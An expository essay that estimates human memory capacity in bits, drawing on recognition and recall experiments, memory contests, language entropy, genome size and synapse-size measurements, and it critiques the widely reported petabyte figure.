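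People also remember fewer pictures when the pictures are similar or shown only briefly. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment in which people recognized about 85% of 400 doors, but accuracy fell by 20% when the experimenters removed the details around the doors. *Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory* cites a finding that people remembered 80% of pictures shown for 120 milliseconds, but only 50% of those shown for 50 milliseconds.

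### Recalling without a prompt

In all these tests, people see the right answer and have to pick it out. Standing also tested recall, where people have to produce the answer themselves. Groups of ten students studied 200 items, spent 40 minutes writing down everything they could remember, and then took a recognition test on pairs.

| Material | Recognized, out of 200 | Recalled, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
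| Pictures | 175 | 51.6 |
| Printed words | 134.5 | 24.5 |
| Nonsense syllables | 48.5 | 11.25 |

For pictures, people wrote descriptions, usually about six words long, such as "Train crossing a trestle". Other people then judged whether each description fitted a picture in the series.

People recognized three to five times as many items as they recalled, but recall can still reveal more bits of information. Standing drew his words at random from a dictionary of 25,000, so each word had a 1 in 125 chance of being on the 200-word list. A correctly recalled word therefore carries log₂ 125, or about 7 bits, and 24.5 such words carry about 170 bits. Wrong words lower this to perhaps 150. On the recognition test, people were right 84% of the time, which gives about 0.36 bits per word, or 70 bits for the whole list.

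So the test with the lower score extracts about twice as much information, even though it misses the many words that people knew they had seen but couldn't produce. A count of items from one test is a poor guide to the number of bits, and neither test captures everything a person remembers.

### Memory contests

Memory for random digits and shuffled cards is much easier to measure in bits than memory for snapshots, because the number of possibilities is known exactly and nobody can guess the answers from general knowledge. In the 5 Minute Binary contest, competitors study random 0s and 1s for five minutes and then have 15 minutes to write them down. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a record of 1,467 digits. Each digit is one bit, so the record holder memorized about 4.9 bits per second of study.

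In Speed Cards, competitors memorize the order of a shuffled deck as fast as they can. There are 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders, so the order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder memorized it in 12.74 seconds, or about 17.7 bits a second. Recall starts five minutes after the deck first appears, so competitors can't simply keep repeating the cards to themselves for a few seconds.

The imaginary spy needed nearly 14 hours of looking at pictures to carry 3,400 bits, while the digit champion reproduced almost half that amount after five minutes of study. Contestants usually do this by imagining the items along a familiar route, which links meaningless digits to places they already know.

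These rates are poor guides to how much people take in over a lifetime, though. They come from the world's best competitors working at full effort, who have to remember the digits only until the end of the round. Landauer's readers retained 1.2 bits a second, but some of them had to remember what they read for days.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, use the contest records to help argue that nearly everything people do runs at about 10 bits a second. They collected existing results from laboratory studies, video games, contests and ordinary work, and converted them all to bits per second.

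They count the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist works at 10 bits a second. The pair told The Transmitter that at this rate the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

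How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change what appears on the page. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, therefore calls the result a "task-relevant" rate. An experimenter measuring a pianist would have to count force, because it changes the music.

To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 65 bits, and a record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Their main figures are:

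| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in reaction-time experiments | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

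Ten bits a second is a rough figure, since several activities run three to five times as fast. Some of the spread must come from differences in method. People are estimated to speak at 39 bits a second but listen at 13, presumably because the higher estimate assumes that speech is less predictable. The spread is still small compared with the rate at which the senses take in information, which Zheng and Meister put at about 10⁹ bits a second.

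They use the rate to set a ceiling on how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Landauer assumed a 70-year lifetime with 1.47 × 10⁹ waking seconds, which would give a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.8 gigabytes.

This ceiling is about 15 times Landauer's billion bits. The two figures are compatible because the ceiling assumes that people spend every waking second learning at a memory champion's pace and never forget anything. Landauer's readers read three words a second, which is at least 15 bits of English, and retained less than a tenth of it. Even if people took in 45 bits a second, the top rate for reading, the lifetime total would be 6.6 × 10¹⁰ bits.

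Photographic memory would break the limit if it existed. Zheng and Meister found one report that comes close, about a person who studied a random pattern of 10,000 dots for two minutes and could combine it in her mind with another pattern on a different day. That would require taking in more than 80 bits a second, but they know of no study that has confirmed the report. An artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight would be within the limit. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he took in only about 4 bits a second.

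### Learning that people don't notice

All these figures come from tasks people do deliberately. Much more information reaches the brain, and some of it might leave a lasting trace that contests and typing tests don't detect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. At 10 bits a second, the same child would have learned less than 10⁹ bits.

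People remember things they never tried to learn. In *The lower bounds of massive memory*, Draschkow, Reinecke and colleagues asked people to spot distorted objects among normal ones, then gave them a surprise memory test, on which they did better than chance. But this doesn't exceed the limit, since even Brady's volunteers, who were trying hard to remember details, needed only about 6 bits a second on Landauer's model.

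Zheng and Meister answer the objection with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. In normal surroundings, a kitten sees lines at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only lines within a range of about 40 degrees. A kitten that learned this narrower range perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. Such patterns are much the same in every part of the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each location.

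The 2 bits look too low as a measure of what the kittens stored. They measure how much a kitten's uncertainty about the next line falls. Recording the middle and width of the range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits. That is still tiny, so the example does show that the brain can learn very little from a large amount of input. But the angle of lines is about the simplest thing to learn from seeing. A person also learns what thousands of objects, faces and materials look like, and there is no reason to expect a few numbers to describe all that.

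In the main published reply, a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accepted the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, according to Xie and Alanwar. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued that this control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times in 2024 that counting these unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar use the 10-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

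A high rate of control doesn't imply a large memory. Someone who trips on a kerb makes a burst of rapid corrections and keeps no record of them. An estimate of storage would have to count the lasting changes that practice makes, for example in someone who has learned to skate, and nobody has measured those in bits.

Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, quotes Meister's reply that much faster unconscious learning is possible in principle, but that "there's no actual known counterexample". The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unconscious learning, like riding a bicycle, is hard to measure in bits. The ceiling of 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits is convincing for facts, texts and events that people attend to, but it is a guess for skills and perceptual learning.

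### Flashcards for life

Most of the tests so far took place within minutes or days of study. Spaced repetition is a way to remember things for decades by reviewing flashcards at longer and longer intervals. Software schedules each card for about when the learner would otherwise forget it. Users have long records of what they remember and how much review it takes.

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports an estimate by Wozniak, based on such records, that each daily minute of review can maintain 200 to 300 new items a year. Ten minutes a day for 80 years would then give at most

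300 × 10 × 80 = 240,000 items.

The essay allows up to a kilobyte per item and arrives at a limit of about 240 megabytes, or 1.9 × 10⁹ bits.

The apparent close match with Landauer's totals depends on counting each flashcard as a kilobyte. At 1.3 bits a letter, a kilobyte is about three pages of English, but a typical card asks only for a word or a date. Picking one word out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. At that rate, 240,000 cards come to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

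The number of items also reflects limited review time more than limited memory. The estimate uses the top of Wozniak's range and assumes ten minutes of review a day from birth. By the same formula, an hour a day would give 1.4 million items, if people could keep up that pace. The estimate also counts only what people maintain with flashcards, which excludes nearly everything they remember about their own lives.

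The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much study time lasting recall takes. At 17 bits a card, a lifetime of reviews yields about 0.23 bits per second of study, compared with 5 to 18 in the contests, where the memories need to last only a few minutes.

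## How small can a person's knowledge be compressed?

One way to estimate how much someone knows without a memory test is to write down what they know or can do as briefly as possible and count the bits. For example, someone who can multiply any two three-digit numbers can solve 810,000 problems, and a list of the answers at 20 bits each would take about 16 million bits. A long multiplication program of a few hundred bytes gives the same answers, so nobody needs more information than that to multiply three-digit numbers, whatever form the skill takes in the brain.

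The length of the code is an upper bound on the information needed to do what the code does, but the brain may use more storage than that. This program doesn't reproduce the slips a tired person makes or her memory of learning the method at school. The few hundred bytes also don't include the computer needed to run the program.

### A language in 1.5 megabytes

Mollica and Piantadosi asked how many bits it would take to pick out what an English-speaking adult has learned about the language from everything a child might have had to learn instead. They were after the order of magnitude, and gave three figures for each part of the language:

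| Part of the language | Lower (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes (distinct speech sounds) | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is about 1.5 megabytes, roughly an eightieth of Landauer's billion bits. Spread over 18 years, that is 1,900 bits a day, which a child could absorb in about 16 minutes at Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second.

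The figure for phonemes assumes 50 sounds at 15 bits each. For word forms, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. Specifying an average word would take 43 bits for someone who knew only how common each sound is, but 16 for someone who could also predict each sound from the three before it. Mollica and Piantadosi extrapolated this trend to 10 bits a word. The total leaves out the sound patterns themselves, which a child also has to learn.

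Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that syntax takes less than 100 bytes, which seems very small. They chose 111 textbook sentences with as little structure in common as possible and counted the ways to group the words in each. "Bill met John" has two groupings, (Bill met) John and Bill (met John), so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so it takes about 14 bits. The 111 sentences together take 697 bits, but someone who stored only those bits could parse only those sentences. The estimate does not include the learning ability a child starts with, which would have to account for parsing new sentences. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the total for language hardly changes.

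Word meanings make up 96% of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi imagined a space with many dimensions in which similar meanings lie close together. Before a child learns "accordion", she has no idea where in the space it belongs. Afterwards she can place it within a small region, even if she isn't sure whether concertinas count. The information she has gained depends on how much smaller that region is than the whole space. To estimate this, they took 10,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and compared each noun's distance from its near neighbours with its distance from remote ones. The results were mostly between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. They settled on 1 bit and 300 dimensions:

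40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits.

The upper figure uses 2 bits for each of 500 dimensions. The lower one doesn't use the space. It is based on the assumption that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! possible pairings, so this takes log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits, which is about 14 bits per word.

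The upper figure for meanings is 72 times the lower one, compared with about three times for word forms. Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge that there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of. The 300 dimensions come from a model of word use that Landauer published with a colleague in 1997, and other work suggests anything from 100 to 500. The calculation also treats each word separately, although someone who knows what a canary is needs few extra bits to learn "goldfinch". But people may know a word much more precisely than its distance from its nearest neighbour suggests.

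The formula for meanings also seems to be too low by a factor of two. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate the information gained in N dimensions as (N/2) log₂(R/r), where R and r are the standard deviations of the whole space and of the smaller region. Their one-dimensional formula for speech sounds implies that it should be N log₂(R/r). Correcting this would raise the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits and the total to about 3 megabytes, which is still within their range.

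These estimates leave out tone of voice, conversational tact, the accents of people one knows, and which words tend to occur together. They also leave out skills, such as playing the accordion, and personal facts, such as which uncle owned one.

### Guessing the next letter

Anything people read or learn by heart adds to this total, but predictable text adds less. Shannon measured predictability in 1951 with a guessing game. A person reads part of a passage and guesses the next letter until she gets it right, then moves on to the following letter. The experimenter can then replace the passage with a list of how many guesses each letter took, such as 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 2. An identical twin who would make the same guesses could rebuild the passage from this list, which compresses well because most letters take only one guess.

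According to Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Shannon concluded that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting only letters and spaces. He couldn't narrow the range because many different sets of probabilities would lead people to make the same guesses about the next character. Mahoney thinks the estimate of 1.3 bits from a later gambling experiment is too high, because people overrate unlikely events. His own simulations suggest about 1 bit, and capitals and punctuation add about a quarter of a bit.

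Language models make this easier to measure because they give a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The average number of bits a model needs per token is an upper bound on the text's entropy, since a better predictor would need fewer.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran one of Meta's Llama models on 925 stories from Reddit. The model needed about 3.7 bits a token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits a character. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on newly published text collected in July 2026, to reduce the chance that it was in the models' training data. The best model overall, Google's Gemma-4-31B, needed 0.73 bits a byte for English fiction, 0.60 for news and 0.56 for encyclopedia articles. A byte of English is nearly always one character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*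 (2026) gives an estimate, made without a language model, of 0.77 bits a character for older books stripped of everything but letters and spaces.

Some of the lower figures come from models that can take more of the text into account. Shannon thought that predictions stop improving after about 100 characters of context. But *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that predictions on web pages keep improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were much harder to predict. One bit per character is still a fair round figure for English, although recent news and reference articles take only about 0.6 bits.

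Mahoney estimates that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. At 1 bit per character, that compresses to a billion bits. The match with Landauer's estimate looks like a coincidence, because Mahoney's figure covers all the language a person encounters or produces, and Landauer's readers retained less than a tenth of what they read.

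Smith describes the Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews who memorised the Babylonian Talmud and could name the word at a given place on a given page. The Talmud has 5,422 pages of about 2,800 characters each, or 15 million characters. At 5 bits a character, they would have needed to store 76 million bits. Smith also applies the gambling experiment's figure of 1.3 bits a character, which gives about 20 million bits, and treats this as a confident lower limit on human memory. But only someone who knows the language well enough to predict the text could store it at the lower rate. Smith notes that some of the group, perhaps all, apparently felt unable to interpret what they had memorised, so they may have had to store a good deal more for each character.

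### Counting the decoder

The figure of one bit per character leaves out the prior knowledge of English that the twin in Shannon's game, or a language model, uses to predict the text. Mahoney's benchmark, in which programmers compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, includes the size of the decompression program in the score. Otherwise someone could put a copy of the file inside the program and report a compressed size of almost zero.

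The program needed to decompress a text can be far larger than the text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. Together, the compressed text and the model were 140 times the size of the original. Gzip, an ordinary compression program that takes up a few kilobytes at most, compressed the same text to 32%.

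A more useful bound comes from a contest in which entrants had to fit both a language model and its training code into 16 megabytes (OpenAI, *What Parameter Golf taught us*). *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell from 1.22 to 1.06 bits a byte on web text that the models hadn't seen. So 16 megabytes, or 128 million bits, is enough to predict English about as well as Shannon's players did, not counting the standard software that any such program runs on. Anyone can check this by running the program. The bound is about ten times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, but it concerns a different skill, since a program that predicts web pages this well could still be very bad at explaining what an accordion is.

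When the decoder is capable, much of a short message's apparent success can come from the decoder itself. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small AI model attempt a problem, ask a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and try again. On school maths problems that the larger model could solve and the small one had failed, the small model solved 23% after receiving the ten answers. A full answer from the larger model would have taken about 3,200 bits. But the small model still solved 19% when it answered its own questions, and so received no bits from the larger model. On harder contest problems, it solved 11% using its own answers and 7% using the larger model's.

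Human memory also discards a lot, which makes it hard to say what a compressed version has to reproduce. People usually keep the gist of a text and lose the wording. Mahoney points out that this saves little. If there are 1,000 ways to word a sentence, forgetting which one the author chose saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and an ordinary sentence might take 100. Forgetting the content saves much more, and a summary that drops content can be as short as anyone likes. A compressed record of one reader's memory of a novel would have to include the scenes she remembers and her mistakes about them. A short summary is therefore weak evidence of a small memory unless someone has specified which questions people must be able to answer from it.

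### From genome to culture

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can take four forms, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Files that use a whole byte for each pair take 3 gigabytes.

Much of the human genome is repetitive or has no known function. One sequence of about 300 letters, called Alu, occurs more than a million times and makes up about 11% of the genome. Smith estimates that the part that codes for proteins or regulates genes contains only about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

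A genome also takes far less space if the reader already has another one. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives about 125 megabytes for one person's differences from a reference genome, and thinks that better encoding could reduce this to a few megabytes. That seems right, since a person has about 5 million small differences, or one for every 600 letters. Recording each one takes about 11 bits for its position and another bit or two for the change itself, or roughly 8 megabytes in total.

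Smith described a chain that starts with the genome. DNA directs the production of RNA, which directs the production of proteins. Proteins and other chemicals interact within each cell and guide the growth of the brain, which learns and contributes to culture. If each stage depended only on the one before, the finished person could contain no more information than the stage with the least. Similarly, someone whose only news of a battle is a 20-word telegram can't learn more about the battle than the telegram contains, however long she studies it.

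The smallest stage in Smith's count is the network of chemicals in a cell. He started with 23,000 proteins, one for each gene, and 10,000 other important chemicals. He assumed that each is directly affected by two others, and allowed enough bits to record the strength of each effect to within 11%. The total was 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. It rises to 32.4 million bits if the many segments of RNA that cells cut and splice also play a part. He then took 2% of each figure, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% alike. He concluded that the blueprint for human intelligence, as opposed to that of an "unintelligent" animal, fits in 6 or 81 kilobytes.

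The 2% is hard to justify. Two texts can match in 98% of their letters and still need a long list of corrections, because the list must include the position of each change. Smith cross-checks his figures by counting the differences between the two genomes within the working part, at 10 bits each. This gives 1 megabyte, or 250 to 500 kilobytes if he counts only some of the changes. He gets back to his first figures only by shrinking the result again. Even a correct figure would cover only the changes from chimpanzee to human, so the decoder would already have to be able to build a chimpanzee.

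Experience also enters the chain after its smallest stage, so, as Smith accepts, the limit doesn't apply to anything a person learns. At his rate of 5 bits a second, a person reading and listening takes in 2.4 million bits in about eight waking days and 32.4 million in under four months. His method can limit only what is inborn, and arguments about human values use the genome in the same way.

### One person and the average person

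Branwen starts instead with the average adult brain and argues that relatively few extra bits would turn its description into that of a particular person. The essay cites one estimate that simulating a brain's neurons and connections would take 8,000 terabytes. Much of that presumably describes wiring that works much the same way in everyone. Some of it may not be needed, since patients who lose the use of half their brain to epilepsy surgery typically recover well.

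The records that distinguish one person from another are much smaller. Branwen estimates at most 100 bits for IQ and personality tests, less than 2 megabytes for sixty years of daily diary entries, and less than 10 gigabytes for everything a person writes.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on comparing an uncompressed figure, the 8,000 terabytes, with figures for individuals that are mostly compressed. By Smith's reasoning, describing the inborn part of an average brain takes no more than the 750 megabytes of the genome, and probably much less. The rest of the description would cover what people commonly learn. If the whole description came to about a gigabyte, a difference of 100 megabytes between two people would no longer look negligible.

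Branwen also argues that people are simple because a few facts about them predict many others. One study that the essay cites used samples of people's Facebook posts to predict 13% of the variation in their IQ scores. That saves very little in bits. Recording an IQ score to the nearest point takes about 6 bits, and if the scores follow a bell curve, predicting a share s of the variation saves

½ log₂(1/(1 − s)) bits.

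Predicting 13% of the variation in a trait saves 0.1 bits per score. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in a typical trait to genes, but predicting that half perfectly from genes would save only half a bit. Personality takes little space to store anyway, since more than a thousand such scores fit in a kilobyte.

Memories are harder to leave out. A woman's close friend can often predict what she will order, how she will vote and which jokes she will like. A program that predicted her as well as the friend does might pass for her in most conversations, but it would lack facts that only she knows, such as where she hid her mother's ring. If anyone could predict her answers to 99 out of 100 questions, a program could score 99% without containing any of those facts.

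Branwen thinks such facts matter less than people suppose. People who reread old diaries often notice how much they have forgotten, yet they don't seem to have become someone else. That may be true, but it is a claim about personal identity, which counting bits can't settle. An estimate of a person's knowledge can leave out what they have forgotten, but it has to include everything they can still recall. If Landauer's estimate of that amount is roughly right, the difference between two people's knowledge could be as much as hundreds of millions of bits, minus whatever they both know.

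## How many bits could the synapses hold?

People who estimate memory from the brain's hardware usually count synapses. Von Neumann instead got 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits by counting the signals that reach the nerve cells in a lifetime. He applied the rate for sense receptors to all 10¹⁰ nerve cells.

Von Neumann's calculation counts the same information more than once, because most nerve cells receive their signals from other nerve cells rather than from the outside world. If a cell in the eye reacts to a flash of light and signals a second cell, which signals a third, the calculation counts the flash three times. It also assumes that the brain keeps every signal, without considering where it could store them. If the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each would have to hold 1.4 million bits to store von Neumann's total. The best-known measurement of what one synapse can hold is 4.7 bits.

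Synaptic capacity is the number of synapses times the bits per synapse. Both numbers are uncertain, especially the number of synapses.

### How many synapses are there?

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in small samples of tissue and scaling up. Merkle found published totals between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵.

Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, reviewed the numbers behind such totals. Estimates of the neuron count range from 30 billion to 138 billion. Many textbooks give 100 billion, but more careful counting methods give 86 billion. Estimates of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to about 30,000. Nowinski multiplies the two numbers and halves the result, because every synapse joins two neurons, which gives between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 2.1 × 10¹⁵ synapses.

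The halving is right only if the number per neuron includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them. The figure of 30,000 comes from a study of human cortex that found about 4.5 million synapses for 158 neurons. Dividing the synapses by the neurons counts each synapse once, so halving the result makes the total too low.

Multiplying all 86 billion neurons by the number of synapses per neuron in the cortex causes a larger error in the other direction. It gives far too many synapses, because about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of these are tiny cells that receive only about four inputs each. It seems safer to start from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Nowinski cites an estimate of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses there. The rest of the brain probably has far fewer, so a total of around 2 × 10¹⁴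 is reasonable.

AI Impacts has a similar count, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, but takes its best guess of 10 to 100 terabytes from a 2012 article by the journalist Forrest Wickman. Wickman explained neuroscientists' usual guesses by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, which gives 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse. AI Impacts couldn't tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores, so it didn't know how to adjust their range to its own count.

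That choice is cautious but inconsistent, because the top of Wickman's range comes from the same multiplication with fewer synapses. Anyone who accepts AI Impacts' synapse count and one byte per synapse should accept 180 to 320 terabytes. Evidence that a synapse holds less than a byte would be a good reason for a lower figure. To hold a full byte, a synapse would need 256 distinguishable strengths.

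### Seventeen pairs of spines

Bartol and colleagues looked for that kind of evidence in preserved brain tissue. They couldn't measure a synapse's strength directly there, so they used its size. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites, and many synapses sit on spines, which stick out from a dendrite and have a tiny, bulb-shaped head on a short neck. Spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses.

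Spine heads vary in size, but this variation could be mostly accidental. If two synapses with the same history could easily end up with one head twice as big as the other, a twofold difference in size would not be evidence that their histories differed. The researchers therefore needed to compare synapses with the same history. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, and the same cell responds.

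The researchers reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of tissue from the CA1 part of an adult rat's hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories. The block contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay completely inside it. Ten pairs of these spines shared both an axon and a dendrite. Earlier reconstructions from two other rats supplied 7 more pairs.

The spine heads within a pair were nearly the same size. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, so the larger head in a typical pair was about 18% bigger than the smaller one. When the same axon formed synapses on two different dendrites, the median was 0.39, so the larger head was typically more than twice as big. Those spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

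Large pairs and small pairs matched equally well in proportion to their size, so the distinguishable sizes should be a constant ratio apart, like the frequencies of notes on a piano. Bartol and colleagues set the ratio so that a spine would fall within the interval for its own size 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. On a bell curve, 69% of values lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Each size is therefore larger than the one below it by a factor of

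1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17.

The largest head was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of steps needed to cover that range is

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits. With a stricter threshold of 76%, the result is 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

### Are there really 4.7 bits?

At the 69% threshold, a synapse falls in the wrong interval 31% of the time. These errors reduce the information in its size, just as errors limited the spy in the photograph example, who was right 83% of the time, to a third of a bit per answer. If the synapse errors are split evenly between the two neighbouring sizes, they remove about 1.2 bits, leaving 3.5.

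More seriously, the formula also gives a positive number of bits where it should give zero. For spines on different dendrites, with a variation of 0.39, it gives seven sizes, or 2.8 bits. But those spines were no more alike than random ones, so their sizes show no sign of a shared history, and a measure of how precisely history sets a synapse's size should give zero bits. The formula gives more because it divides up the whole range from the smallest spine to the largest, and most spines are far from either end.

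It is possible to allow for this by asking how much more alike the matched spines are than the unmatched ones. Matched heads typically differ by a factor of 1.18 and unmatched heads by a factor of about 2.28. If the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, which looks roughly true, the information that a synapse's size carries about its history is

log₂(log 2.28 / log 1.18) ≈ 2.3 bits.

This estimate could be too low because the calculation treats every difference within a matched pair as random. Activity at a neighbouring synapse might have affected one spine but not the other. Bartol and colleagues also note that errors in their reconstruction may have made matched spines look less alike than they were. For CA1, anything from 2 to 5 bits per synapse seems compatible with the data. Even 2 bits is more than many researchers had assumed when they treated a synapse as an on-off switch,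 which holds one bit.

### A second method and a different region

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by size and put the smallest in a bin with every head that differed from it by no more than the typical difference within a matched pair. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and so on, which produced 24 bins.

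If the spines were spread evenly over the 24 bins, each spine would represent log₂ 24, or 4.59, bits. The actual distribution wasn't quite even, and its Shannon entropy was 4.1 bits.

The newer method is much less sensitive to unusual spines. When the researchers added one very large spine head from a 1989 study, the older method gave 39 sizes instead of 26, while the newer one gave 25 instead of 24.

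The two methods were applied to the same piece of rat brain, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. Samavat and colleagues also used only the 10 matched pairs from the block, and their estimate of 24 sizes has a standard error of 5.4. They report a variation of 0.12 within pairs rather than 0.083, mostly because they used a different formula for the standard deviation of two values.

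The bins also seem too narrow. Each bin is as wide as the median difference within a matched pair, so about half of the matched pairs differ by more than one bin's width and must fall into different bins. If synapses with the same history usually end up in different bins, some of the 4.1 bits must be noise.

Estimates are lower in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (2018), Bromer, Bartol and colleagues implanted electrodes in two rats and stimulated one side of the brain to strengthen its synapses. They examined the tissue 30 minutes later, using the other side as a control. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues applied the newer method to the same tissue and to tissue from two more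 rats, examined two hours after stimulation.

| Synapses | Older method (bits) | Newer method (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Dentate gyrus, not stimulated | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after stimulation | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Dentate gyrus, 2 hours after stimulation | – | 2.7 |

The estimates rose partly because stimulation produced more very small and very large spines. Matched pairs also became more alike, but with only 10 pairs on one side and 8 on the other, the change wasn't statistically significant. The extra bit measures how many different sizes the synapses came in, not the information stored in them, so it doesn't mean the rats had learned anything.

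The unstimulated side shows the problem with the formula. Bromer and colleagues found the same median variation, 0.46, in matched pairs and in spines paired at random, yet the formula still gives 2.7 bits. Comparing matched with unmatched pairs, as above, would give zero bits. The synapses there may well store information, but the matched pairs don't provide evidence of it.

Most human synapses are in the cortex, so the figure for cortical synapses matters more than either of these. In their paper on stimulation, Samavat and colleagues discuss a study of the visual cortex in mice, where spine heads fell into two broad groups, small and large. The researchers suggested that synapses there switch between two states, which would mean each could hold one bit. Samavat and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because paired synapses also had similar sizes within each group. But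 the study didn't work out how precisely the pairs matched.

### The petabyte

At 4.7 bits each, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 9.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 120 terabytes. The table shows the total in terabytes under other assumptions.

| Number of synapses | 1 bit each | 2 bits each | 4.7 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 10¹⁴ | 13 | 25 | 59 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 25 | 50 | 118 |
| 10¹⁵ | 125 | 250 | 588 |

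None of these reaches a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), the figure most news reports gave. That figure came from the publicity around Bartol and colleagues' paper, which gives no total for a whole brain. The Salk Institute, where several of the researchers worked, announced the result under the headline *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016). Terry Sejnowski, one of the paper's senior authors, said the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold to "at least a petabyte", according to *Salk Finds Brain's Capacity Equal to a Pentabyte of Data* (Times of San Diego, 2016). Popular Science, in *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought*, added that a petabyte of MP3s would take 2,000 years to play.

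A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so storing one at 4.7 bits per synapse would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses. That is five to nine times AI Impacts' count and more than the top of Merkle's range. It falls within Nowinski's range only because that range includes 30,000 synapses per neuron.

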